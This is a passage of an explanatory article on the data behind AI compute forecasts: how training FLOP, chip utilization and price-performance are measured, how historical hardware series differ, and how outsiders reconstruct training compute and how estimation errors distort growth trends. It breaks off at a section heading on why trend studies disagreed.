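# Historical Compute and Training-Cost Data for AI Forecasting: Sources and Shared Repositories

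## What compute and cost data are, and how forecasts use them

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. The compute used for notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to the Our World in Data article *Scaling up* (2025). Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and compute is easier to measure than data or research ideas. Many forecasters therefore estimate where AI is heading by starting from compute's past growth and what companies have paid for it.

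### FLOP, training runs and utilization

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed as the number of operations per second. A machine that runs at 100 FLOP/s for one minute performs 6,000 FLOP. Our World in Data gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card that would complete about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if it ran at full speed for a year. Training the largest model on record in January 2025 took about 45,000 times that.

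The count depends on conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI, counts this as two FLOP in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Some measuring software counts it as one, so comparing figures that use different conventions can introduce an error of a factor of two. Chips work faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, counts each operation as one FLOP regardless of number format.

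In a training run, a cluster of chips processes data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. Training compute is the total FLOP of the run, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the length of the run in seconds. For example, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the first training stage of EngGPT2, a small language model with a focus on Italian, used 256 Nvidia A100 chips averaging 70.74 trillion FLOP/s each for about eight days, or 691,200 seconds. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1.25 × 10²² FLOP.

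Meta's Llama 3 405B took three thousand times as much compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at roughly 400 trillion FLOP/s. At that pace, the run would take 67 days without interruption, and faulty chips alone interrupted it 148 times.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. No large run reaches the peak, largely because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical of large runs. Nvidia lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in the usual 16-bit format, so Meta's 400 trillion is about 40% utilization. EngGPT2's chips reached 22.6% in that first stage.

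A utilization figure is easy to misread on its own. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports a measured 558 trillion FLOP/s on H100s, which is 56% of Nvidia's listed peak but 70% of the maximum that an engineering handbook considers achievable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilization in steady operation, or 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. But it used the newer B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 trillion, more than Meta got from each H100. Epoch AI looked for an upward trend in utilization and found weak evidence of one, in data that it considered poor.

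### From the price of a chip to FLOP per dollar

Price-performance is the computing speed, or the amount of computation, that one dollar buys. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000, so a dollar bought 989 trillion divided by 26,000, or about 38 billion FLOP/s. Converting that speed into an amount of computation requires assuming how long the chip will run and what share of its peak speed it will reach. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed two years of service at 35% utilization. Two years is 63 million seconds, and 38 billion × 0.35 × 63 million is about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

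That figure covers only the chip. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that chips account on average for only 44% of hardware and energy costs, with servers, networking and electricity making up the rest. Including those costs would cut the figure by more than half. Newer chips raise it again. By Epoch AI's numbers, Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. So 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is a fair working value for recent hardware, if utilization doesn't drop. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on whether small developers can catch up with large ones, instead uses 10¹⁷, based on a 2021 source.

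### Spending times price

Most compute-based forecasts use one identity:

*compute of the largest run (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × FLOP per dollar*

The computation used in the largest training run equals the spending on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. This is true by definition, so forecasters only need to estimate how fast each factor grows. The growth factors multiply, so if spending triples in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, the largest run grows 4.2-fold.

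An AI system's performance also depends on algorithmic efficiency, the performance that developers get from each FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a third of that next year. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines multiplies spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency to get the "effective compute" available in a given year. The report then makes its forecast by comparing that supply with the amount that an AI system able to transform the economy might need.

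Within one family of models, performance can track compute closely. Before training Llama 3 405B, Meta's researchers predicted its score on a benchmark of exam-style questions by fitting curves to much smaller training runs and to the older Llama 2 models. The prediction was only slightly low. Over longer periods, algorithms also change, and forecasters need a separate estimate of that change.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The run uses 10⁸ × 10¹⁸ = 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the largest known run, which Epoch AI lists as Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Projecting this five years ahead requires growth rates for spending and price-performance, and published sources give quite different pairs of rates.

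*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives a fast pair of growth rates. It divides fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4-fold growth in price-performance to get 3.57-fold growth in spending. For a slow pair, Epoch AI's 2023 report puts growth in spending on large-scale systems at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.58, which can be paired with the hardware rate of 1.3 above.

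| | Fast pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 3.57× | 1.58× |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| Spending on the run after five years | $58 billion | $1 billion |
| FLOP per dollar after five years | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute of the run after five years | 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The results differ by a factor of 84 despite the same starting point. Nearly all of the difference comes from spending, which differs 58-fold, while FLOP per dollar differs by less than 50%. Spending would still account for most of the difference under other hardware estimates. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a yearly growth factor of 1.37 for FLOP per dollar, taken from Epoch AI's dashboard, and Epoch AI's newer series, which weights each chip by its sales, gives 1.49 since 2023. Over five years, the difference between growth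 factors of 1.3 and 1.49 compounds to a factor of two.

The fast pair fits recent years better. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, whereas the slow pair implies that it doubles each year. But the fast pair would require someone to pay $58 billion for a single training run, so a forecaster can accept the historical data and still doubt that the growth will continue.

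The 3.57 figure was calculated by division, not measured from spending data. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs model by model for frontier models (the ten with the most training compute at the time of release) and found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew fivefold a year and cost grew 2.4-fold, FLOP per dollar must have roughly doubled every year, and none of the hardware series shows growth that fast. Different samples and years probably explain part of the mismatch. The move to faster, lower-precision number formats, which Cottier and colleagues leave out of their own hardware rate, likely explains another part. Combining growth rates from these works can therefore produce a projection that none of them supports.

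Epoch AI's 2023 report gives two projections, eight years apart, for when the most expensive training run will pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The first uses the growth rate for all the systems in its dataset, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, and gives 2032. The second, the author's best guess, uses a rate of 0.2 and gives 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The first projection starts from $3.27 million for an actual 2022 model, and the second from an assumed $380 million in 2025. Starting from $380 million, the faster rate would reach the threshold around 2031.

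Starting values also affect forecasts, though less than growth rates do. If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹⁸, the $100 million run shrinks to 10²⁵ FLOP. The fast pair makes up that tenfold difference in 17 months, and the slow pair in a little over three years.

The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Threefold annual growth compounds to 243-fold in five years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and those bounds compound to 9-fold and 14,000-fold over five years. The estimate measures how fast the price of running openly available models falls at a fixed score on one science test, so it is only a rough guide to training. Even so, better records of chips and spending would leave much of the uncertainty about capabilities unresolved.

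### Four meanings of "training cost"

The spending factor is ambiguous because writers use "training cost" for four different sums of money. Amortized cost is the part of the hardware's value that a training run uses up, usually plus electricity. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware used to train the model. Cloud-price cost is the run's chip-hours multiplied by the chip's public rental price. Whole-development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay.

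The choice between amortized and acquisition cost can change a figure by more than an order of magnitude. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million amortized and $800 million to acquire the hardware. The 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar above spreads a chip's price over two years of use, so it applies to amortized cost. Multiplying it by GPT-4's acquisition cost would overstate the compute by a factor of twenty.

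Costs outside the final training run are harder to see. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Published figures can also understate the final run itself. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented Swiss model, gives about 6 million chip-hours for the main run, excluding failures and downtime. The developers estimate that a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours.

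### Where the figures come from

No single kind of source covers both sides of the identity. Even a simple chart of chip prices has large omissions. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision with purchase price and, according to its notes, excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The table lists the main kinds of source and their gaps.

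| Kind of source | What it records | Who publishes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications and purchase prices | Peak speed in each number format; price per chip | Chip makers and sellers; Epoch AI and Our World in Data compile them | Speed in real use, private discounts, servers, networking, electricity |
| Cloud price lists | Rent per chip-hour | Cloud companies | Negotiated rates; the costs of developers that own their chips |
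| Developers' papers and technical reports | Training compute, chip type and number, sometimes utilization and chip-hours | Companies, universities, public laboratories | Usually the dollar cost, earlier experiments and failed runs |
| Outside reconstructions | Estimated training compute and cost of single models | Mainly Epoch AI | Confirmation by the developer; the weakest compute estimates may be off by a factor of about 30 |
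| Chip sales estimates | Chips sold per quarter and their combined capacity | Epoch AI | Whether the chips are running yet, and on what work |
| Data-centre records | Location, power capacity, construction dates | Epoch AI, from satellite images and permits | Which models a site trains |
| Company accounts and funding reports | Revenue, investment, capital spending | Companies and the press; Epoch AI compiles them | The cost of any one model |
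| Reports that the law requires | Facts that a statute asks for, such as training compute above a threshold | Developers and regulators | Models outside the law's scope; whatever regulators keep confidential |

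## Price and performance records of computing hardware

Economists have studied the falling price of computers since the 1950s. Their longest series go back to hand calculation and adding machines. Newer series start in 2006 or later and cover graphics processing units (GPUs) and other chips that AI developers use. Forecasters can use these records to support almost any doubling time for FLOP per dollar between about one year and nearly five years.

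### From hand calculation to the personal computer

The standard long series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. It traces the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006, using prices and performance figures he collected for 253 devices.

Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War only added, while a personal computer in 2006 could play chess or simulate a car crash. To compare such different machines, Nordhaus defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He took this baseline partly from a 1909 publication by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine.

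Nordhaus compared devices up to about 1944 by how long they took to add numbers. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed its operator multiplied by repeated addition. For machines from World War II until around 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND that combines memory, calculation time, the time to read and write data, and word length, which is the number of digits a machine handles at once. For later computers he used benchmarks, which time a machine on a fixed set of programs. He chained these measures into a single index. On that index, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that engineers conventionally rate at one million instructions per second, is about 150 million times as powerful as hand calculation.

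Errors can build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The timings implied that the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in the index. This 15% gap is small after growth of that size, though the test covered only arithmetic, not the more complex programs in modern benchmarks.

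To turn purchase prices into costs, Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, 10% yearly depreciation and a 10% real interest rate, and added operating costs. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion when adjusted for inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages.

Nearly all of this came after a break in the trend around 1944. Before then, productivity in computing had grown by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the whole economy. The cost per computation then fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after 1980. These rates are logarithmic. In ordinary percentages, the amount of computation a dollar bought grew by 45% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 90% a year after that, doubling every 1.9 and 1.1 years respectively.

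The oldest figures are the least reliable. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same early machine differed by as much as a factor of three. An error that large hardly affects the post-war rates, but it could noticeably change the pre-war trend, because the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

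### Public lists of historical machines

For the years after 1945, Nordhaus relied on lists that others had compiled. The US Army Research Laboratory had surveyed early electronic computers in detail, and John McCallum maintained an online list that covered performance up to 2003. Nordhaus posted his own spreadsheet online, with 14 pages of calculations. Coyle and Hampton (2023) studied computing prices into the era of cloud computing. They thanked Nordhaus for sharing his data workbook and planned to deposit their own data at the University of Cambridge.

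The top speed in TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, which Nordhaus calculates as growth of 87% a year. But a supercomputer can be faster just because it is larger, and the 2006 machine had 131,072 processors. Speed also cost more on large machines. IBM's Blue Horizon, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer in 2004. The ranking therefore reflects how large a machine someone was willing to build, and it can't replace a price series.

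*Trends in the cost of computing*, by the AI Impacts research project, brings together several long series. AI Impacts noticed that the price axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft seemed to be off by about seven orders of magnitude compared with other sources. Such an error wouldn't change the growth rate, but it would make a forecast badly wrong if its starting value came from the chart. The survey also covers a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (61-fold per decade) and floating-point operations per second per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years (20-fold per decade).

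By the 2010s, the fast growth in the last decades of Nordhaus's data seemed to have ended. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the price per unit of speed of the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. Performance per dollar had therefore gone from doubling every 1.2 years to doubling every three to five years.

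### Series for GPUs and AI chips

*Trends in GPU price-performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) presented Epoch AI's first large GPU series, which covers 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined two earlier collections, one of 223 GPUs from a research organisation called the Median Group and one of 413 from Sun and colleagues (2019), and removed duplicates and near-identical versions. They also dropped cards from before 2006, partly because datasheets rarely stated those cards' speed in FLOP/s.

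Across this sample, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known models, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 is too wide to establish that these chips improved faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the difference arose because AI laboratories had moved to better cards over time. They recommended 2.5 years as the general doubling time, which matches the assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report.

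Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also analyzed a third subset, the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month, and found a doubling time of 2.95 years, or tenfold growth in 9.8 years. This is close to the fast end of AI Impacts' slower range. Both figures track the best-value hardware on the market, which seems to improve more slowly than the average card.

A dataset built from earlier ones also inherits their errors. In 2018, the Median Group estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in that work, which the group later corrected. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published the code for their charts but couldn't publish the merged data, so outsiders can't check the figures for individual cards.

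Anyone can download Epoch AI's later hardware database, which began with just over 100 chips and now lists more than 170. It covers chips used to train notable models and others clearly built for machine learning. Speeds come from datasheets, and launch prices from news coverage and price archives. The database includes Google's TPUs and other custom chips, which Our World in Data leaves out of its price-performance chart.

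When Epoch AI announced the database, it reported that leading AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. Its published growth rates for speed alone differ considerably. In the same announcement, it put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year, but it also finds that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the same doubling time, based on 47 chips.

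Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT found a much faster rate in a narrower set of chips. For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), they assembled data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve and found that peak 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 41% a year, doubling about every two years.

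The newest series, from Epoch AI, weights each chip by its sales. It divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The estimate is based on 12 quarters, from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

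### Why the series disagree

**Number format.** A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and on which of its circuits do the arithmetic. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100 at 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 7.8 × 10¹³ for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 3.1 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication that Nvidia introduced in 2017. At the listed price of $15,000, a dollar buys 1.3 billion FLOP/s by the lowest figure and 21 billion by the highest. A series that switches from ordinary arithmetic to tensor cores includes this jump on top of any other improvement in the chips.

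Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's main series uses only 32-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor cores as soon as a chip has them, and use 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. They justify the switch by arguing that ordinary and tensor cores compete for the same space on the chip. This makes sense for measuring what buyers got, but the new formats and circuits raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold within a few years, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that this will happen again. Growth of 62% a year for 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,000. Dividing that by ten leaves growth of about 43% a year, which is much closer to Epoch AI's 36%. This rough correction suggests that the one-time jump accounts for most of the difference.

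Epoch AI's own 16-bit series also has this problem. It has separate columns for ordinary and tensor speeds, but both list 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's B200. For the H100, the ordinary column lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the tensor column lists 9.9 × 10¹⁴. The ordinary column therefore shows a 17-fold increase from the H100 to the B200, while the tensor column shows a 2.2-fold increase.

The most extreme mixture of number formats is in a 2024 chart presented by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip to 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that number formats can't keep getting shorter, so extrapolating this trend would give a bad forecast.

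To compare number formats on one scale, the sales-weighted series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so the product stays the same. Nvidia's B300 is an exception, because its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed. That probably explains why Epoch AI rates the GB300 a third higher than the GB200 in performance per dollar, although its hardware database lists the same 16-bit peak for both generations. A developer who trains in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't get that gain.

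Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's sample mixes gaming cards with professional ones and gives each card equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. The MIT sample has only data-centre products from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. The choice of sample affects both speed and price, and the two effects can cancel out. In 32-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed grew by 51% a year, compared with 28% in Epoch AI's work. Yet speed per dollar grew by 31% a year in their data and 30% in Epoch AI's, because Nvidia's data-centre chips also became more expensive.

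Most of the chip series use launch prices rather than street prices. For data-centre chips, these are partly guesswork, because Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best products and large customers negotiate their own terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they had no price for them.

A launch price also stays fixed, while the prices buyers pay change. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with general inflation, that price cut makes the chip 25% better value in this series by the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, without any technical progress. Google and Amazon mainly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI enters these chips at the cost of procuring them from manufacturing partners. This makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times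 as cost-effective as an H100, but an outside buyer would probably have to pay more than the procurement cost.

Price trends also depend on which product is priced. Chip series use the price of the chip or the card it sits on, while Nordhaus used the price of the whole computer. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor, and the processor was getting cheaper faster than the rest of the machine. The same issue arises for AI clusters, where Cottier and colleagues found that chips make up less than half of hardware and energy costs.

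Nordhaus and the sales-weighted series adjust prices for inflation, while Epoch AI's database and Del Sozzo and colleagues do not. Without the adjustment, the sales-weighted growth rate falls from 49% to 45% a year, which reduces growth over ten years from 54-fold to 41-fold. A forecast of spending in dollars not adjusted for inflation should use the lower rate.

**Peak or achieved speed.** All the chip series use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. Nvidia calculates these at a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. Achieved speed is also limited by how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample, this rate grew by only 23% a year, or less than eightfold over ten years. Peak speed grew far more over the same period, so the gap between peak and achieved speed could widen.

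Benchmarks avoid this problem by timing real programs, but they also give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two commercial benchmarks on the same 30 computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one and 38% on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers couldn't explain the difference.

The trend in a price-performance series depends partly on the years it covers. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, rejects doubling times of two to three years as a guide to the future. It updates a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and describes a continuous trend from 1900 to 2023. A curve that starts in 1900 will tend to bend upwards because it includes the slow decades before the Second World War. Nordhaus's figures show sharp accelerations around 1945 and 1985, but also a slowdown between them and a milder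 one after 1995, so they only weakly support the idea that growth always speeds up. Very short series can mislead in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series would have shown almost no growth if it had stopped in mid-2024.

### Ten years at each rate

The two rates for peak speed give very different ten-year forecasts. Doubling every 2.3 years multiplies speed by about 20 (2^(10/2.3)), while doubling every 1.43 years multiplies it by about 127 (2^(10/1.43)). The slower rate, from Epoch AI, covers 16-bit speed across many manufacturers, mostly without the gain from tensor cores. The faster rate, from Del Sozzo and colleagues, covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and includes that gain.

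Neither number can be used as the growth rate of FLOP per dollar, because chip prices rise too. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, Nvidia's launch prices would quadruple in ten years. Dividing the 127-fold performance gain by four gives roughly the 31-fold gain that their per-dollar rate implies. The table converts all rates to ordinary yearly growth and extends each price-performance series over ten years.

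| Series | What it measures | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard tasks per dollar on whole computers, 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years | 600× |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest 32-bit speed per dollar, up to 2017 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years | 4–10× |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 32-bit peak speed per dollar, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years | 17× |
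| Epoch AI, hardware database | Cost-effectiveness of leading AI chips | 30% | 2.6 years | 14× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit peak speed per dollar, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years | 31× |
| Epoch AI, sales-weighted | Peak performance per dollar of all chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | 54× |

Without Nordhaus and AI Impacts, whose data end before most of today's AI chips appeared, the range narrows to between 14-fold and 54-fold, with the top still about four times the bottom.

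The sales-weighted series is the best starting point for forecasting what large developers' budgets will buy over the next year or two, because it reflects the chips companies buy and estimates of what they pay. It is risky for a ten-year forecast because a single product generation produced most of its growth. Over that horizon, growth of 30 to 40% a year is easier to defend. The lower end assumes no further gain from new number formats, and the upper end assumes that chip designers will keep finding improvements comparable to tensor cores.

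A forecaster estimating how many chips a future cluster will contain, or how far a new chip will exceed an export limit, should use Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rate for peak speed, with allowance for the one-time jump. Someone reconstructing the compute of a past training run should use the chip's entry in Epoch AI's database, in the number format the developer used. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate is better suited to estimating what a university or hobbyist can do with consumer cards. Nordhaus's series is most useful for judging whether a growth rate could last for several decades. In his data, the rate changed markedly about every ten to twenty years after 1945.

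## Training compute, reported by developers or reconstructed by outsiders

Some developers publish a model's training compute, as Meta did for Llama 3 405B. For many other models, outsiders have to reconstruct the figure from whatever the developer disclosed, and the result may be nearly exact or wrong by a factor of thirty. Forecasters extrapolate compute trends from data that mix both kinds of figure.

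### Estimating from chips and time

If a developer discloses its chips and training time, an outsider can use the hardware method to estimate training compute, multiplying the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and the utilization.

Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 chips for ten days or 100 chips for 25 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores. At 30% utilization, the calculation is:

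2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Both the utilization and the number format are Epoch AI's assumptions. At 50% utilization, the top of the typical range, the result would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, reported training it on one V100 for a week, but not the number format or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. If a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI may infer it from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its newest TPUs.

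### Counting operations

The counting method needs no information about hardware, only the size of the model and the amount of data:

*training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs*

An epoch is one pass through the training data. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The six is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes two, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it calculates how the prediction error depends on each parameter and on each signal between the layers, and each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

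The formula can also be used to estimate the number of training tokens from compute and parameter count. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies that it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, using the total would overstate training compute 15-fold.

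Even for ordinary models, the formula is an approximation. Epoch AI also calculated compute layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Tripling the compute per token to include the backward pass, then multiplying by the number of tokens, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole run.

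The short formula, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 37% more. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into lists of numbers. The model only looks these numbers up, which takes almost no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large modern model. For very long texts, the formula underestimates compute because it omits the part of a transformer's arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

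Epoch AI prefers counting when it has the information for both methods, because utilization is usually a guess. The two methods can give similar results. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applies both to five systems. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, counting gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The largest gap among the five was 41%, for a project that trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design.

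These systems were well documented, though, and Amodei and Hernandez confirmed most of their figures with the original researchers. They had less information about Google's translation system. Its production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version whose compute they could calculate, but made one pass through it instead of ten. Its training compute was therefore 10 to 100 times as large, and they used a multiplier of 32, the geometric midpoint.

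### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark as a function of compute. For a model with unknown compute, it uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It then checks whether the estimates stay similar when it leaves out some scores. Any information about the developer's chips can narrow the estimate.

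This benchmark method estimates how much compute a typical model in the comparison group would have needed to reach the same scores. A developer with better algorithms needs less, so the method overstates the compute it used. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, comparing a new model with models from a year earlier would give an estimate about three times too high. Epoch AI limited this problem for leading language models of 2024 by comparing them only with models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.

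Researchers studying how compute affects scores need to exclude compute estimates derived from a curve fitted to those two variables. Such an estimate will lie close to the curve whatever the true compute was, so including it would make the relationship look stronger without adding evidence. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these entries out.

### Confidence classes and what an error does

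Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, each defined by a 90% confidence interval. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" value within a factor of about 31. Directly reported figures are Confident, and so are hardware estimates in which only the utilization is missing. The label describes the least certain of three numbers (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its label indicates.

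Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. OpenAI withheld the model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction from the estimate, so its top is nearly a thousand times its bottom.

Errors this large can distort a growth rate. Suppose a forecaster estimates growth from two models released five years apart, and the newer one actually used 3,125 times as much compute, which is fivefold growth a year. If the compute figure for the newer model is ten times too high, the forecaster will calculate a 31,250-fold increase, or 7.9-fold growth a year. The tenfold error multiplies the yearly growth factor by the fifth root of ten, about 1.6.

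| Error in the newer model's compute | Error in the yearly growth factor | Growth the forecaster sees if the true rate is 5× |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.25 | 4.0× to 6.2× |
| Factor of 10 | 1.58 | 3.2× to 7.9× |
| Factor of 31 | 1.99 | 2.5× to 9.9× |

If a forecaster starts from the overestimated model and extends the overestimated growth for another five years, the same mistake enters the projection twice, and the result will be 100 times too high.

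Fitting a trend to more models makes it more reliable, as long as the errors in their compute estimates are independent. With eleven models spaced six months apart, a tenfold error in the last estimate changes the fitted yearly growth multiplier by a factor of only 1.23. But if all the recent estimates rely on the same wrong assumption about utilization, or on the same outdated comparison group, adding more estimates like them won't correct the trend.

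### Why the trend studies disagreed

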